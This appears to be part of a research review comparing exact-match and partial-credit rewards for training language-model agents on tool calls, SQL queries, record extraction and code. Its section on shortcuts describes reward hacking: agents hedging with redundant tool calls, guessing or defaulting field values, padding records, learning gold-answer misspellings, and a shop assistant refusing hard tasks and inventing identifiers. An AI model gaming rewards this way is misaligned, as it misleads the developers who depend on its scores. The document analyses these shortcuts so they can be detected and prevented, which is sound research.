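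The low starting point again favours partial credit. If every question had a 9.2% chance of success, 62% of groups of five rollouts would contain no exact answer. The training questions were probably harder, since they came from the most difficult dataset in the earlier work the team followed.

The results call for caution because the team picked each run's best checkpoint on the same questions it used for the final score, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. Word overlap in one short answer is also only loosely comparable to correct fields in a record. "Harlow Paper" shares most of its words with "Harlow Paper Ltd", but a wrong invoice total has no such partial match.

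The same paper describes two earlier comparisons on search agents. R1-Searcher found that token F1 worked better than exact match in a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model. A study of deep-research agents with at least 3 billion parameters found that token F1 did worse, because the model trained on it stopped giving final answers. Token F1 did better than exact match after the researchers added a penalty for not answering. The model with 0.8 billion parameters never stopped answering, although its plain F1 reward had no such penalty.

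### Database queries

Text-to-SQL means turning a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The usual binary reward is 1 if the model's query and the gold query return the same results. Partial credit can depend on the result, such as how many of its cells are right, or on the text of the query.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Every Step Counts*, tested partial credit for the queries an agent runs before its final answer. Their method, FineStep, gives a step 0 if its query is invalid or repeats an earlier one, and otherwise 1 plus the share of the correct result's cells that the query returned. The final answer still gets the execution reward only if its result is entirely correct.

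Suppose someone asks how many boxes of toner are on the paper supplier's invoice. The correct result is a single cell containing 6. An agent might first list both invoice lines, which returns four cells: copy paper, 40, toner and 6. This result has a recall of 1 because it includes the correct cell, a precision of 0.25 because the other three cells are not needed, and an F1 of 0.4.

Recall was the best basis for the credit. On BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 66.6% with ordinary GRPO and 68.1% with FineStep, which uses recall. When Dai and colleagues replaced recall, the score fell to 67.0% with precision and 66.8% with F1, both hardly better than GRPO. They explain that precision and F1 penalise a broad first query even when it finds the right information.

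FineStep also changes how each step gets credit for the final result, so comparing it with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. Tests that remove one part of FineStep at a time are more informative. The table gives their results on BIRD for a 4-billion-parameter model, where the final answer is the most common one from eight attempts.

| Training | Questions right |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6% |
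| GRPO, final result only | 66.2% |
| FineStep, final result only | 66.0% |
| FineStep without credit for cells | 67.2% |
| Full FineStep | 68.5% |

Credit for cells added 1.3 points. FineStep's new way of distributing the final reward did slightly worse than GRPO when used without any credit for intermediate steps.

The choice of training algorithm again matters about as much as the choice of reward. GSPO, another algorithm that rewards only the final result, scored 68.1% in the same test. With a single answer per question instead of eight, GSPO and FineStep tied at 67.0%. FineStep's main advantage was on hard questions, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.3% with FineStep and 49.7% with GRPO. That fits the idea that partial credit helps most when complete success is rare.

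Other text-to-SQL studies are harder to use as evidence. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, reports that Think2SQL compared training methods with binary rewards and with partial credit for precision, recall and the number of results, and found fine-grained rewards important for difficult questions. The survey also charts results from many papers by type of reward, but the models differ in size and training, so the chart can't show which reward is better.

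*ReEx-SQL* (2025) removed the parts of its reward one at a time. Every removal lowered performance, and removing the reward for a correct execution result lowered it the most. This supports rewarding a correct final result but doesn't show whether nearly correct results should get partial credit.

Research teams have also made opposite choices. *Reward Blindness* (2026) reports that the developers of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 kept a binary execution reward because they thought additional rewards made training unstable. Reasoning-SQL adds credit for choosing the right tables and columns, for overlap with the gold query's text, for valid syntax and for a language model's judgment. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) gives 0.2 to any query that runs but returns the wrong result, however close that result is. *Progress-SQL* (2026) notes that other recent work instead rewards the proportion of matching columns and cells.

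A reward for text overlap with the gold query gives a lower score to a correct query that is written differently. It can also give a high score to a query that copies nearly all of the gold text but returns the wrong rows because of a single incorrect condition. A reward for matching cells in the result avoids the first problem, but it can still give credit to a query that returns wrong rows.

### Extraction and tables

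No published experiment appears to have trained the same model to extract records from documents, once with exact-match reward and once with partial credit, while keeping everything else the same. Record extraction is the task closest to the invoice example, and several teams have already chosen partial credit for it.

*Extract-0* (2025) uses the average similarity of the fields as its reward, but gives zero if the output isn't valid JSON or lacks a required field. It compares numbers by relative difference and dates by how far apart they are. The paper argues for this reward on the grounds that exact string matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. That is a good reason to compare values more leniently, but a binary reward can do that too.

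*MedRepBench* (2025) trained a model to turn medical reports into lists of test results, each with a name, value, unit, normal range and abnormality flag. The reward was the average recall over those five fields. Training with it on 800 reports raised average recall by 6% over the version trained only by imitation. This reward can therefore work, but a binary reward might have done as well or better. Because the test also measured average recall, the gain doesn't show how many more reports the model got entirely right.

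*Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning* (2025) gives the model credit for correct numbers and for a valid format. It compares the numbers only if the model has identified the right type of outcome, which prevents the kind of leakage that *MATCH* describes. *RL-Struct* (2025) used graded rewards to train models to produce JSON, but its comparison of GRPO with two other training algorithms doesn't test which reward works better.

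There also seems to be no direct comparison of item-level F1 and whole-table success as rewards for agents that fill tables from the web. Whole-table success would probably be too rare for most agents to learn from. If an agent completes a table correctly 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success.

Item-level F1 would provide more information, but its exact definition matters. *A-MapReduce* (2026) describes it as the overlap between the two tables' collections of cells, optionally labelled by column. Suppose an agent lists three companies with their founding years but puts each year next to the wrong company. All six cells are in the right columns, so item-level F1 is 1 by this definition, while row-level F1 is 0 because no row is right.

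Training on that version of item-level F1 would not reward the agent for putting the years in the right rows. Row-level F1 would, and it would still score a table with most rows right above one with none. It may be a useful compromise for training, but this needs testing. A scorer could also match the rows by company first and then count correct cells.

### Partial credit at larger scale

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how a team at the online retailer Shopee used ToolRL's reward to train CompassMax-V3-Thinking, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than the small models in ToolRL's experiments. The team kept the formula unchanged, including the range from −3 to 3 for correctness. For extraction tasks, they wrote a separate reward that checks whether the JSON is valid, the required keys are present and each field is right, then combines the results into one graded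 score.

The Shopee team had a practical reason to prefer graded rewards. Generating rollouts with such a large model takes a lot of compute, and groups with identical rewards waste much of it. The team chose harder tasks and sampled more rollouts, which reduced the rate of such groups by 17%. They also changed several rewards to vary more within groups, but about 5% of groups still had identical rewards.

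On Shopee's test of extracting product attributes, the finished model scored 88.0% and its predecessor scored 86.3%. Many things changed between the two models, including the training data and the use of long reasoning, so the reward may have contributed little or nothing to the gain.

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses another graded reward for its main results. It gives 0.2 for a readable list of calls, up to 0.3 for tool names and up to 0.5 for arguments, and subtracts 0.1 for each extra call. The order for 1500 shares would earn 0.875. Its code also supports a binary reward like Tool-N1's, so it would be easy to compare the two directly on the same data.

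A useful next experiment would compare the rewards from the two tool-calling studies, ToolRL's credit for single arguments and Tool-N1's fully binary reward. It would train models of several sizes on the same data with each reward, using at least three seeds per setup. Repeating the comparison on an extraction task would show whether the results hold for longer records.

The table summarises the comparisons that report which reward did better. Starting ability is the score before training, and for tool calls it covers only Non-Live tasks. The differences were measured on different tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

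| Task and model | Starting ability | What earned partial credit | Better reward | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B (Qian and colleagues) | 16.0% | Tool names, parameter names, single values | Partial credit | 9.5 points overall |
| Tool calls, Llama-3.2-3B (Qian and colleagues) | 17.4% | Same | Partial credit | About 8 points overall |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B (Qian and colleagues) | 42.5% | Same | Partial credit | 1.6 points overall |
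| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 73.9% or 86.5% | Format | Binary | 1.1 points on average |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 73.9% or 86.5% | Format and function name | Binary | 2.2 points on average |
| Search questions, Qwen3.5-0.8B (*Small Search Agents*) | 9.2% | Shared words | Partial credit | Exact match last with all three seeds |
| Database queries, 4B model (Dai and colleagues) | 65.6% | Correct cells found by intermediate queries | Partial credit, with a binary reward for the final result | 1.3 points |

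## What shortcuts do agents learn under each rule?

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. Partial credit gives a model more ways to do this because the model can earn some points without earning the rest. Exact match has shortcuts too, mainly errors in the gold answers and lucky guesses. Researchers have seen models take some of these shortcuts and have guarded against others without having seen models take them.

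### Points for valid format

The easiest points usually come from valid format, which models can learn quickly. In *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025) used GRPO to train three small models on tool calls. They first gave 0.5 for valid JSON, then cut this to 0.125 because the models no longer needed the incentive. Tool names earned up to 0.375 and arguments up to 0.5. After training, all three models always produced valid JSON, but they got only 22% to 71% of calls right, compared with 1% to 6% before training. The paper doesn't report a model that learned to earn only the format points.

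GRPO limits this shortcut because format points cancel out when it subtracts the group's mean reward, provided every rollout in the group has valid format. The points still matter if a harder attempt risks losing them. Suppose half the reward is for valid JSON and half for correct fields, and invalid JSON scores zero. An agent that tries to extract every field from a long invoice gets them all right 60% of the time and produces invalid JSON otherwise, for an average of 0.60. If it returns only the first few fields, the JSON is always valid and 30% of the fields are right, which earns 0.65. Requiring valid JSON but giving no points for it removes the shortcut, because the full attempt then averages 0.60 and the short one 0.30.

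Paprunia and colleagues observed a related problem. Their models kept adding text such as "This is the correct tool call" before the JSON. A small penalty didn't stop them, but setting the reward to zero for any extra text did. This wasn't strictly reward hacking, because the extra text earned no points. The penalty was probably too small compared with the points for names and arguments. With a penalty of 0.05, for example, an answer with extra text and one more correct argument could still score higher than an answer containing only JSON.

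### Extra tool calls and list items

If a reward measures only recall, extra items don't lower the score, so an agent that can't decide between two tools can call both. Paprunia and colleagues observed this hedging when redundant calls still earned a little credit, though they don't say how often it happened. They removed the shortcut by multiplying the points for names and arguments by the expected number of calls divided by the number the agent made.

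Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, train a model on tasks that another copy of the model writes. They multiply the accuracy score by

1 / (1 + 0.25 × number of extra calls)

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SLCA-GRPO*, score an agent's tool calls with a weighted sum:

score = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × tool names + 0.15 × argument names + 0.20 × values + 0.30 × number of calls

The last term is 1 if the first step has the same number of calls as the gold answer and 0 otherwise. Extra calls also lower the tool-name term, which is an F1 score.

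The table shows whether hedging still improves the expected score under these penalties. It assumes that the task needs one call, that two tools are equally likely to be right and share no argument names, and that the agent knows the correct arguments for both.

| Reward | One guess, on average | Both calls at once |
|---|---|---|
| Paprunia and colleagues, without the penalty | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Paprunia and colleagues, with the penalty | 0.56 | 0.56 |
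| Tool-R0, accuracy score | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| SLCA-GRPO, tool score | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Tool-R0's penalty is too small to stop this hedging. A single call is the better choice only when the agent is more than 80% sure of one tool. Raising the 0.25 to 1 would give the same break-even point as in the second row. Acikgoz and colleagues added the penalty as a precaution and didn't test it in their ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time.

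Under SLCA-GRPO's score, an agent gains nothing by hedging in the first step, but the score is much more lenient in later steps. One redundant call in a second step lowers it only to 0.92, still above the paper's success threshold of 0.9.

Zhan and colleagues observed extra calls in a model they trained with a different method, ToolPO, for comparison. The agent earned credit when a language model judged that it had solved the task, and also for the share of gold calls it got right. In the run they traced, Qwen3-8B went from 1.71 to 3.98 calls per task, while the gold answers had about two. This may be because extra calls didn't reduce the credit for gold calls. The model's final success rate averaged 32% over three runs.

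Qwen2.5-7B failed differently under the same reward. It opened more and more tool calls without closing them, and its success rate fell from 72% to 20%. The team then replaced the judge's verdict with a strict rule that required the right tools, the right number of calls and every mandatory argument. With this rule, the 7B model reached 77%. They didn't try the rule on the 8B model, so it is unknown whether it would have prevented that model's extra calls.

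Lists allow the same kind of hedge. If an agent can't tell whether an invoice is for 40 or 46 boxes of copy paper, it can return two lines, one with each quantity. Field accuracy with optimal matching gives this answer full marks. F1 over the leaves gives it 0.89, less than the 0.94 the agent would average by choosing one quantity.

If the scorer counts shared words, an agent can hedge within a text field by giving two answers. "EUR CHF" gets a token F1 of 0.67 whichever of the two currencies is right, while picking one at random averages 0.50. Requiring an exact match prevents this.

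### Guessed, missing and common values

Paprunia and colleagues also observed models filling in arbitrary values when uncertain, under an early reward with small penalties for wrong arguments. Their final reward keeps this incentive because it divides the number of correct arguments by the number expected, so a wrong argument lowers the score no more than a missing one. Adding arguments that don't belong in the call doesn't lower the score.

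Tool-R0's reward has the opposite weakness, because it scores values only for the argument names that appear in both the predicted and the gold call. For the order for 150 shares, which has four arguments, a wrong amount scores 0.88 and a missing amount scores 0.96, so an agent does best to leave out any argument it is less than about 66% sure of. But a broker can't carry out an order without an amount. Acikgoz and colleagues don't report agents leaving out arguments in this way. Dividing by all the gold arguments would remove the advantage of leaving one out. ToolRL's reward instead favours a wrong amount over a missing one.

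A less obvious shortcut is to fill a field with its most common value. Suppose 90% of the training invoices are in euros and an agent reads the currency correctly 85% of the time. It would score higher by always answering EUR, even under exact match, as long as its errors in other fields are unrelated to the currency. Partial credit makes the shortcut worse because an agent can fill many fields this way without reading the document and still get a respectable score. Under exact match, such a record would almost always score zero.

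None of the three tool-calling papers reports a model that settled on common values, so this is a prediction based on how the scores work. Trainers could include more invoices in rare currencies or give more weight to rare values. Null is often the most common value in optional fields, so trainers could exclude any optional field from the score when it is null in both records.

### Matching the expected length

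Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a model called ThinkJSON to turn manufacturing documents into JSON. Its content reward is

reward = (matching fields / fields in either record + length ratio) / 2

The first term discourages extra fields, because they increase its denominator. The second term, the length ratio, is the length of the shorter record divided by that of the longer one. It rewards matching length regardless of content, so a record of the right length with every value wrong still earns 0.5.

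The reward is also rounded to one decimal place. Suppose an agent returns only the correct supplier, date and currency from the paper supplier's invoice. Its answer has three of the five top-level fields and is about 43% as long as the full record. The formula gives 0.51, which rounds to 0.5, the same reward as a full-length record with nothing right.

Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova included the length term to encourage complete records and don't mention padding. In their test, only 0.27% of ThinkJSON's output was stray or malformed text, a weak sign that it hadn't learned to pad. But they fine-tuned the model on worked examples after reinforcement learning, which could have removed any habit of padding.

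Multiplying the two terms instead of averaging them would remove the shortcut, since a record with no matching fields would score zero. A trainer could also drop the length term, because the count of matching fields already penalises incomplete records. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) combines a length-based reward for written reasoning with a penalty for repetition, which discourages models from repeating themselves to make the text longer.

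### What Shopify's assistant learned

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, observed several shortcuts while training Sidekick, an assistant that helps merchants run their shops. Its August 2025 post, *Building production ready agentic systems*, describes a reward with several gates, in which programs first checked the syntax and schema and language models then judged the content. This is neither exact match nor a count of correct fields.

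The model learned three ways around this grader:

- It explained why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks.
- It used customer tags as a catch-all instead of choosing the proper field.
- It invented identifiers and used values that the schema didn't allow.

In one case, the model was asked for customers whose account status was "enabled" but searched for customers with the tag "enabled". Such a filter can be valid and still find the wrong customers, so a syntax check wouldn't catch it. Shopify doesn't say which part of the reward gave credit for each shortcut, but the judge probably missed this one. Against a gold filter made up of a field, an operator and a value, it would score 0 by exact match. It would score 1/3 by field accuracy if the comparison ignored capitalization, because only the value is right.

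The invented identifiers may have passed the syntax validators because the validators made mistakes. Shopify updated the validators and the judges to recognise all three shortcuts. The validators' accuracy rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.75. After these fixes, the quality of whole conversations matched that of a version trained only on examples, so reinforcement learning had brought no clear improvement on that measure.

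Zhan and colleagues guard against refusals by setting the reward to −0.5 when a task needs a tool and the agent doesn't call one. In one run, the share of attempts with no call fell from 10–15% at the start to almost zero by the fiftieth update. In a separate test, they trained one version with the penalty and one without, and gave neither any other reward for its final reply. By the end, the first made no call in 0.5% of attempts and the second in 14.2%. Since 14.2% is within the first run's starting range, the version without the penalty probably kept skipping calls about as often as it had at the start.

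Penalising every refusal would bring back the incentive to guess. Zhan and colleagues partly avoid this by penalising refusals only when the gold answer contains a tool call. Similarly, a trainer scoring records could penalise a blank field only when the document clearly states the value.

### Learning mistakes in the gold answers

Under exact match, a model can earn more by copying the quirks of the gold answers. In the Afghan press releases, for example, the gold answer misspells "paktia" as "paktya" in 197 records, about 4% of the total. On those records, an otherwise correct answer gets a reward of 1 with the misspelling and 0 with the usual spelling.

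Partial credit doesn't solve this problem. Suppose seven of eight rollouts write "paktia", one writes "paktya", and every other field is right in all eight. The seven each get a reward of 0 under exact match and 0.8 under field accuracy, while the one with "paktya" gets 1 under both. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the misspelled record has an advantage of 2.65 under either rule. If every rollout also got the date wrong, exact match would give no signal, but field accuracy would still reinforce the misspelling. This happens because both rules compare spellings strictly here.

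*Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* explains the flaw but doesn't train a model on this reward, so nobody has observed a model learning this misspelling. If the documents contained a clue to the spelling in the gold answer, a model could learn to follow the clue. Otherwise, it would probably favour whichever spelling is more common.

The post's remedy is a table of known variants, so that "paktya" counts as "paktia", and a check that the answer is one of Afghanistan's 34 provinces. The list of provinces has to come from outside the dataset, because the gold answers include entries such as "southern afghanistan". Giving separate points for a real province would create a new shortcut, since an agent could earn them by always answering "kandahar". It is safer to use the check as a gate that an answer must pass before it can earn points for being correct.

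### Right by luck

A binary reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as a careful reading. Suppose an agent reads seven of the invoice's eight leaves correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing the illegible total. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts is right is 57%. If exactly one rollout is right, GRPO gives its whole record, including the guessed total, an advantage of 2.65.

If the total is the only field that varies, field accuracy gives a correct guess the same advantage as exact match once GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If other fields vary too, the guessed total accounts for only part of the difference between records, so partial credit usually rewards a lucky guess less. The correct total will be different on the next illegible invoice, so the agent mainly carries over the habit of guessing.

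An agent can also reach the right answer after a poor tool call. In an example from Zhan and colleagues, a user asks where an order is. The agent requests the order's history instead of its current status, but the history includes the delivery time, so the reply is correct. Ordinary GRPO gives the whole attempt one advantage, so the correct reply can reinforce the poor tool call that preceded it.

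Zhan and colleagues calculate separate advantages for the tool calls and the reply. With the same data and reward definitions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 76.6% to 79.1% on tasks like those in training, and from 31.9% to 41.0% on τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark.

For extraction, a trainer could require each value to appear in the document. This would catch many invented totals, but it would also reject correct values that the agent had to calculate or convert, such as a date in a different format. Acikgoz and colleagues apply a similar check to the tasks their model generates, giving credit if the values in the gold call appear in the user's question.

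### Why DeepCoder refused partial credit

In programming tasks, unit tests correspond to fields. Each one runs the program on a given input and checks the output. Lambert describes both scoring rules, giving a reward of 1 only if every test passes or giving credit in proportion to the number passed.

The team behind DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a 2025 coding model, chose the all-or-nothing rule. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a program earned a reward only if it passed all 15 of a problem's most challenging tests within a time limit of 6 to 12 seconds. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* says the team chose this rule out of concern that partial rewards "could lead to" reward hacking. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* says the rule is meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only simple cases.

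This is a plausible conjecture about what a model would do. Suppose a problem asks for a yes or no answer and the correct output is "no" in 8 of 15 tests. A program that always prints "no" earns 0.53 under partial credit and 0 under DeepCoder's rule. That rule would still give full reward to a program that had memorised the answers to all 15 tests, so the tests also need to be ones the model hasn't seen.

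The rule also depends on correct tests, because one faulty test can make a correct program fail. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who developed DeepCoder, kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. Their model solved 60.6% of problems on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, compared with 53.0% for the model they started from. This shows that a binary reward can work for a model that already solves many problems, but not that partial credit would have done worse.

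Little later evidence tests the argument directly. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a coding model trained on a similar collection of 24,000 problems, also with a reward for the final outcome. This shows that another team made a similar choice, but it doesn't compare the two rules.

Research on tool calling offers some indirect evidence. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang and colleagues suspected reward hacking when partial credit did worse, but a suspected cause is weaker evidence than an observed shortcut. Paprunia and colleagues did see models hedge with extra calls, which supports the concern that models exploit partial rewards. They penalised the extra calls but kept partial credit for names and arguments. Zhan and colleagues' strict rule prevented a collapse in the 7B model, but it replaced a judge that also gave a yes or no verdict. Their result therefore supports using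 a more reliable check, but is little evidence for or against partial credit.

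## Should the reward and the evaluation be the same score?

The reward and the evaluation don't have to be the same score, and developers often use different ones. For example, in AppWorld, a benchmark for personal assistants, an agent writes Python code to carry out requests, such as transferring money, in a simulator with ten applications, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. Each task has several checks on the agent's reply and on the final state of the applications. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), the training reward is the share of checks that pass, so an attempt that passes three of four gets a reward of 0.75 but counts as a failure in the evaluation.

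*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the same pair of rules on AppWorld. Other teams use full completion for both training and testing there, so AppWorld provides some of the best evidence on whether using separate scores helps.

### Why a different reward can teach more

An evaluation only has to describe the agent's performance. If 1% of an agent's invoices are perfect, an exact-match score of 1% gives the accounts department the information it needs. A reward has to distinguish between the outputs that the policy currently produces, and for this agent exact match would give no signal in 92% of groups of eight rollouts, because all eight would score zero.

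*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes the designer's score, called fitness, from the reward that the learner receives. The optimal reward is the one that produces the highest average fitness across the environments the learner might face when it trains on that reward. By this definition, the reward does not have to resemble fitness.

In one of their simulations, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each time step when it isn't hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. The team tried 3,240 rewards, each giving a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under them for 75,000 steps. Many rewards led to higher fitness than the best reward based on hunger alone, and all of these better rewards penalised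 thirst.

Credit for a correct supplier resembles the thirst penalty. The accounts department can't pay an invoice from the supplier's name alone, but an agent that learns to read suppliers is closer to getting the whole record right. The simulation also shows how easily such a reward can go wrong. Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04 and was lower on either side, and some rewards gave drinking so much weight that the agent ate too little. Singh, Lewis and Barto found the best reward by trying thousands and measuring the fitness each produced, whereas a developer who adopts field accuracy because it seems reasonable hasn't compared it with the alternatives.

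Their second simulation is closer to the situation of an agent that can't yet produce a perfect record. Food came in closed boxes, and in one condition there was none until the second half of the agent's life. The best reward gave credit for opening boxes, so the agent had already learned to open them when the food arrived. Under the best reward based on eating alone, it had to start learning to open them then.

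Sorg, Singh and Lewis say in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that a separate reward helps agents that are limited in their ability to achieve their goals. A learner without limits would find the behaviour that maximises any reward, so the best reward for it would be the evaluation itself. The case for a separate reward should therefore weaken as an agent improves.

### A score the agent has not trained on

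A separate evaluation can also reveal that an agent is gaming the reward. Suppose training on field accuracy raises an agent's average reward from 0.60 to 0.75, but the share of perfect records stays at 2%. The agent may have learned to put null in optional fields and the most common currency in the currency field, which a developer who looked only at the reward could mistake for real improvement.

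Using a separate evaluation score to detect a shortcut works only if the shortcut doesn't raise both the reward and the evaluation score. For example, an agent that learns the misspelling "paktya" from the gold answers will improve on both. To catch this, the developer needs independently checked gold answers.

Gaming is a reason to measure a second score, but the reward and the main evaluation can still be the same. A developer can train and evaluate on exact match while also tracking field accuracy, the number of nulls and the results on a freshly annotated sample.

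### The case for one score

Any difference between the reward and the evaluation can lead training to the wrong behaviour. Suppose some invoices have handwritten corrections to the total. An agent could develop either of two habits:

| Habit | Result | Average field accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the corrections | Total always wrong, other seven leaves right | 0.875 | 0% |
| Work through the corrections | Half the records perfect, the other half with three leaves wrong | 0.813 | 50% |

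The first habit scores higher on field accuracy, and the second scores higher on exact match. An agent that has fully learned the field-accuracy reward will never produce a perfect record on these invoices, even if the accounts department needs one. More training on that reward won't help, because the agent already does what scores highest.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* for using the same strict rule in training and evaluation. They call partial credit an imperfect proxy for success and write that a reward for full completion "has no proxy to drift toward". In their view, developers turn to partial credit because they sample too few rollouts. If an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time, only 34% of groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures, but 81% of groups of 32 do.

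Qwen3-14B was trained on AppWorld with an all-or-nothing reward, large groups and a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The training included the hardest tasks. LOOP, an earlier method that rewarded the share of checks passed, had dropped those tasks as harmful. The trained model completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks, more than 50 percentage points above the starting model, and topped the public leaderboard in February 2026.

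This shows that a strict reward can be enough on a task with many steps. It is weaker evidence that the strict reward was better than partial credit, because Pu and colleagues changed several parts of training at once and gave the finished model more room to work at test time. The systems ranked below it on the leaderboard also used different models and set-ups.

Models sometimes reach the strict goal sooner with strict rewards, too. In experiments by Shang and colleagues, models trained with partial credit stalled on half-right outputs, so partial credit did not speed up training as intended.

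### A reward stricter than the evaluation

A separate reward can be stricter than the evaluation. When a clerk corrects every record, field accuracy is the better evaluation, but exact match could still be the better reward. In the earlier model with ten separately adjustable fields, each right 95% of the time, exact match pushed each field about six times as hard as field accuracy did. Exact match could therefore raise field accuracy faster at that stage, though this is calculated from a simplified model, not observed in training.

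On the invoices with handwritten corrections, the risk is that an agent trained with an exact-match reward would learn to work through the corrections, which produces an average of 1.5 mistakes per record. The clerk would prefer the other habit, which produces one mistake per record.

### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide a learner towards a goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recount a well-known failure. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because each lap earned more reward.

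Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and γ = 1 means no discounting. A cyclist who rides in a full circle returns to the same potential, so without discounting the added rewards sum to zero. Adding F never changes which policy is best. The team also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

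Credit for correct fields looks like a potential. Let Φ be the share of leaves that are right so far, so that each correct leaf of the invoice earns 0.125 as the agent writes it. The difficulty comes at the end of the record. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over an attempt that ends after N steps. Almost everything cancels, leaving

shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

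The potential of the first state is the same whatever the agent does, but the potential of the last state depends on the agent's actions, so it can affect the choice of policy. In an example by Grześ, one ending is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so the learner chooses the ending worth 0.

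His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends. For the invoice, this means taking back all the credit when the agent submits the record:

| Record | Credit while writing | Taken back at the end | Exact-match reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight leaves right | 1.000 | −1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| Total wrong | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Six leaves wrong | 0.250 | −0.250 | 0 | 0 |

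The totals are the exact-match scores. Partial credit for a finished record keeps the 0.875, so in general it isn't potential-based and lacks the guarantee. Ordinary GRPO uses only each rollout's total, so shaping that keeps the guarantee would have no effect on it. Such shaping can help only a method that credits each step separately, such as PPO with a critic.

Even then, the number of correct fields may be a poor potential. Klassen notes that a good potential approximates the reward the best policy could still earn from a given state. Under exact match, that reward is 1 until the first mistake and 0 afterwards, since an agent that writes its record from left to right can't go back and fix an error.

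### Partial credit with the same best policy

Partial credit can still be safe if the designer knows something more about the task. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) propose such a reward in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. They list the intermediate results, which they call reasoning points, from one reference solution per task. The agent earns credit for each point it reaches and keeps the credit even if it never finishes.

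This alone could favour an agent that collects many intermediate results over one that finds the answer by another route. Fu and colleagues therefore add a shortcut rule that counts a point as reached once the agent has reached everything that depends on it, so an agent that reaches the final answer gets full credit for every point. For example, an agent that is expected to look up a purchase order before filling in an invoice would get full marks for a perfect record even if it never opened the purchase order.

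They prove that the best policies under this reward are the same as under an all-or-nothing reward, provided some policy reaches the goal with certainty. This is because the total credit can't exceed the number of points, and only an attempt that reaches the goal earns them all.

The same reasoning applies to plain field accuracy. Only a perfect record scores 8/8, so if the agent can learn to produce one every time, no other policy does better under either rule. Without memorising the gold answers, the agent can't do this for the handwritten corrections, where the better habit succeeds only half the time, or for a stained invoice that fits several different records. The proof also doesn't cover how long training takes, so it doesn't rule out the stalling that Shang and colleagues found.

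In one of the experiments, the task closely resembles filling in a record with independent fields. In this task, Multi-Countdown, an agent solves several separate arithmetic puzzles, one per turn, and succeeds only if it gets them all right. Fu and colleagues compared three rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B: credit only for full success, credit for the share of puzzles solved, and separate credit for each turn. Separate credit worked best, and its lead grew with the number of puzzles.

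Their theory explains this by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average update with its random variation. If the agent solves each of n puzzles with probability p, the ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2) when the reward is for full success, and in proportion to 1/√n when the reward is the share solved. At p = 0.7, going from 8 puzzles to 20 divides the ratio by about 8.5 with the full-success reward, but by only 1.6 with the share-solved reward. With separate credit for each turn, the ratio grows in proportion to √n.

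The next test used synthetic mathematics problems that take different numbers of steps to solve. A language model judged which reasoning points each attempt had reached. The table gives the share of problems solved after equal amounts of training.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Correct final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
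| Share of points reached, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Separate credit for each part of the attempt | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, separate credit did slightly worse than rewarding only the final answer. On the longest problems, only separate credit helped; a single partial-credit score per attempt was no better than the strict reward.

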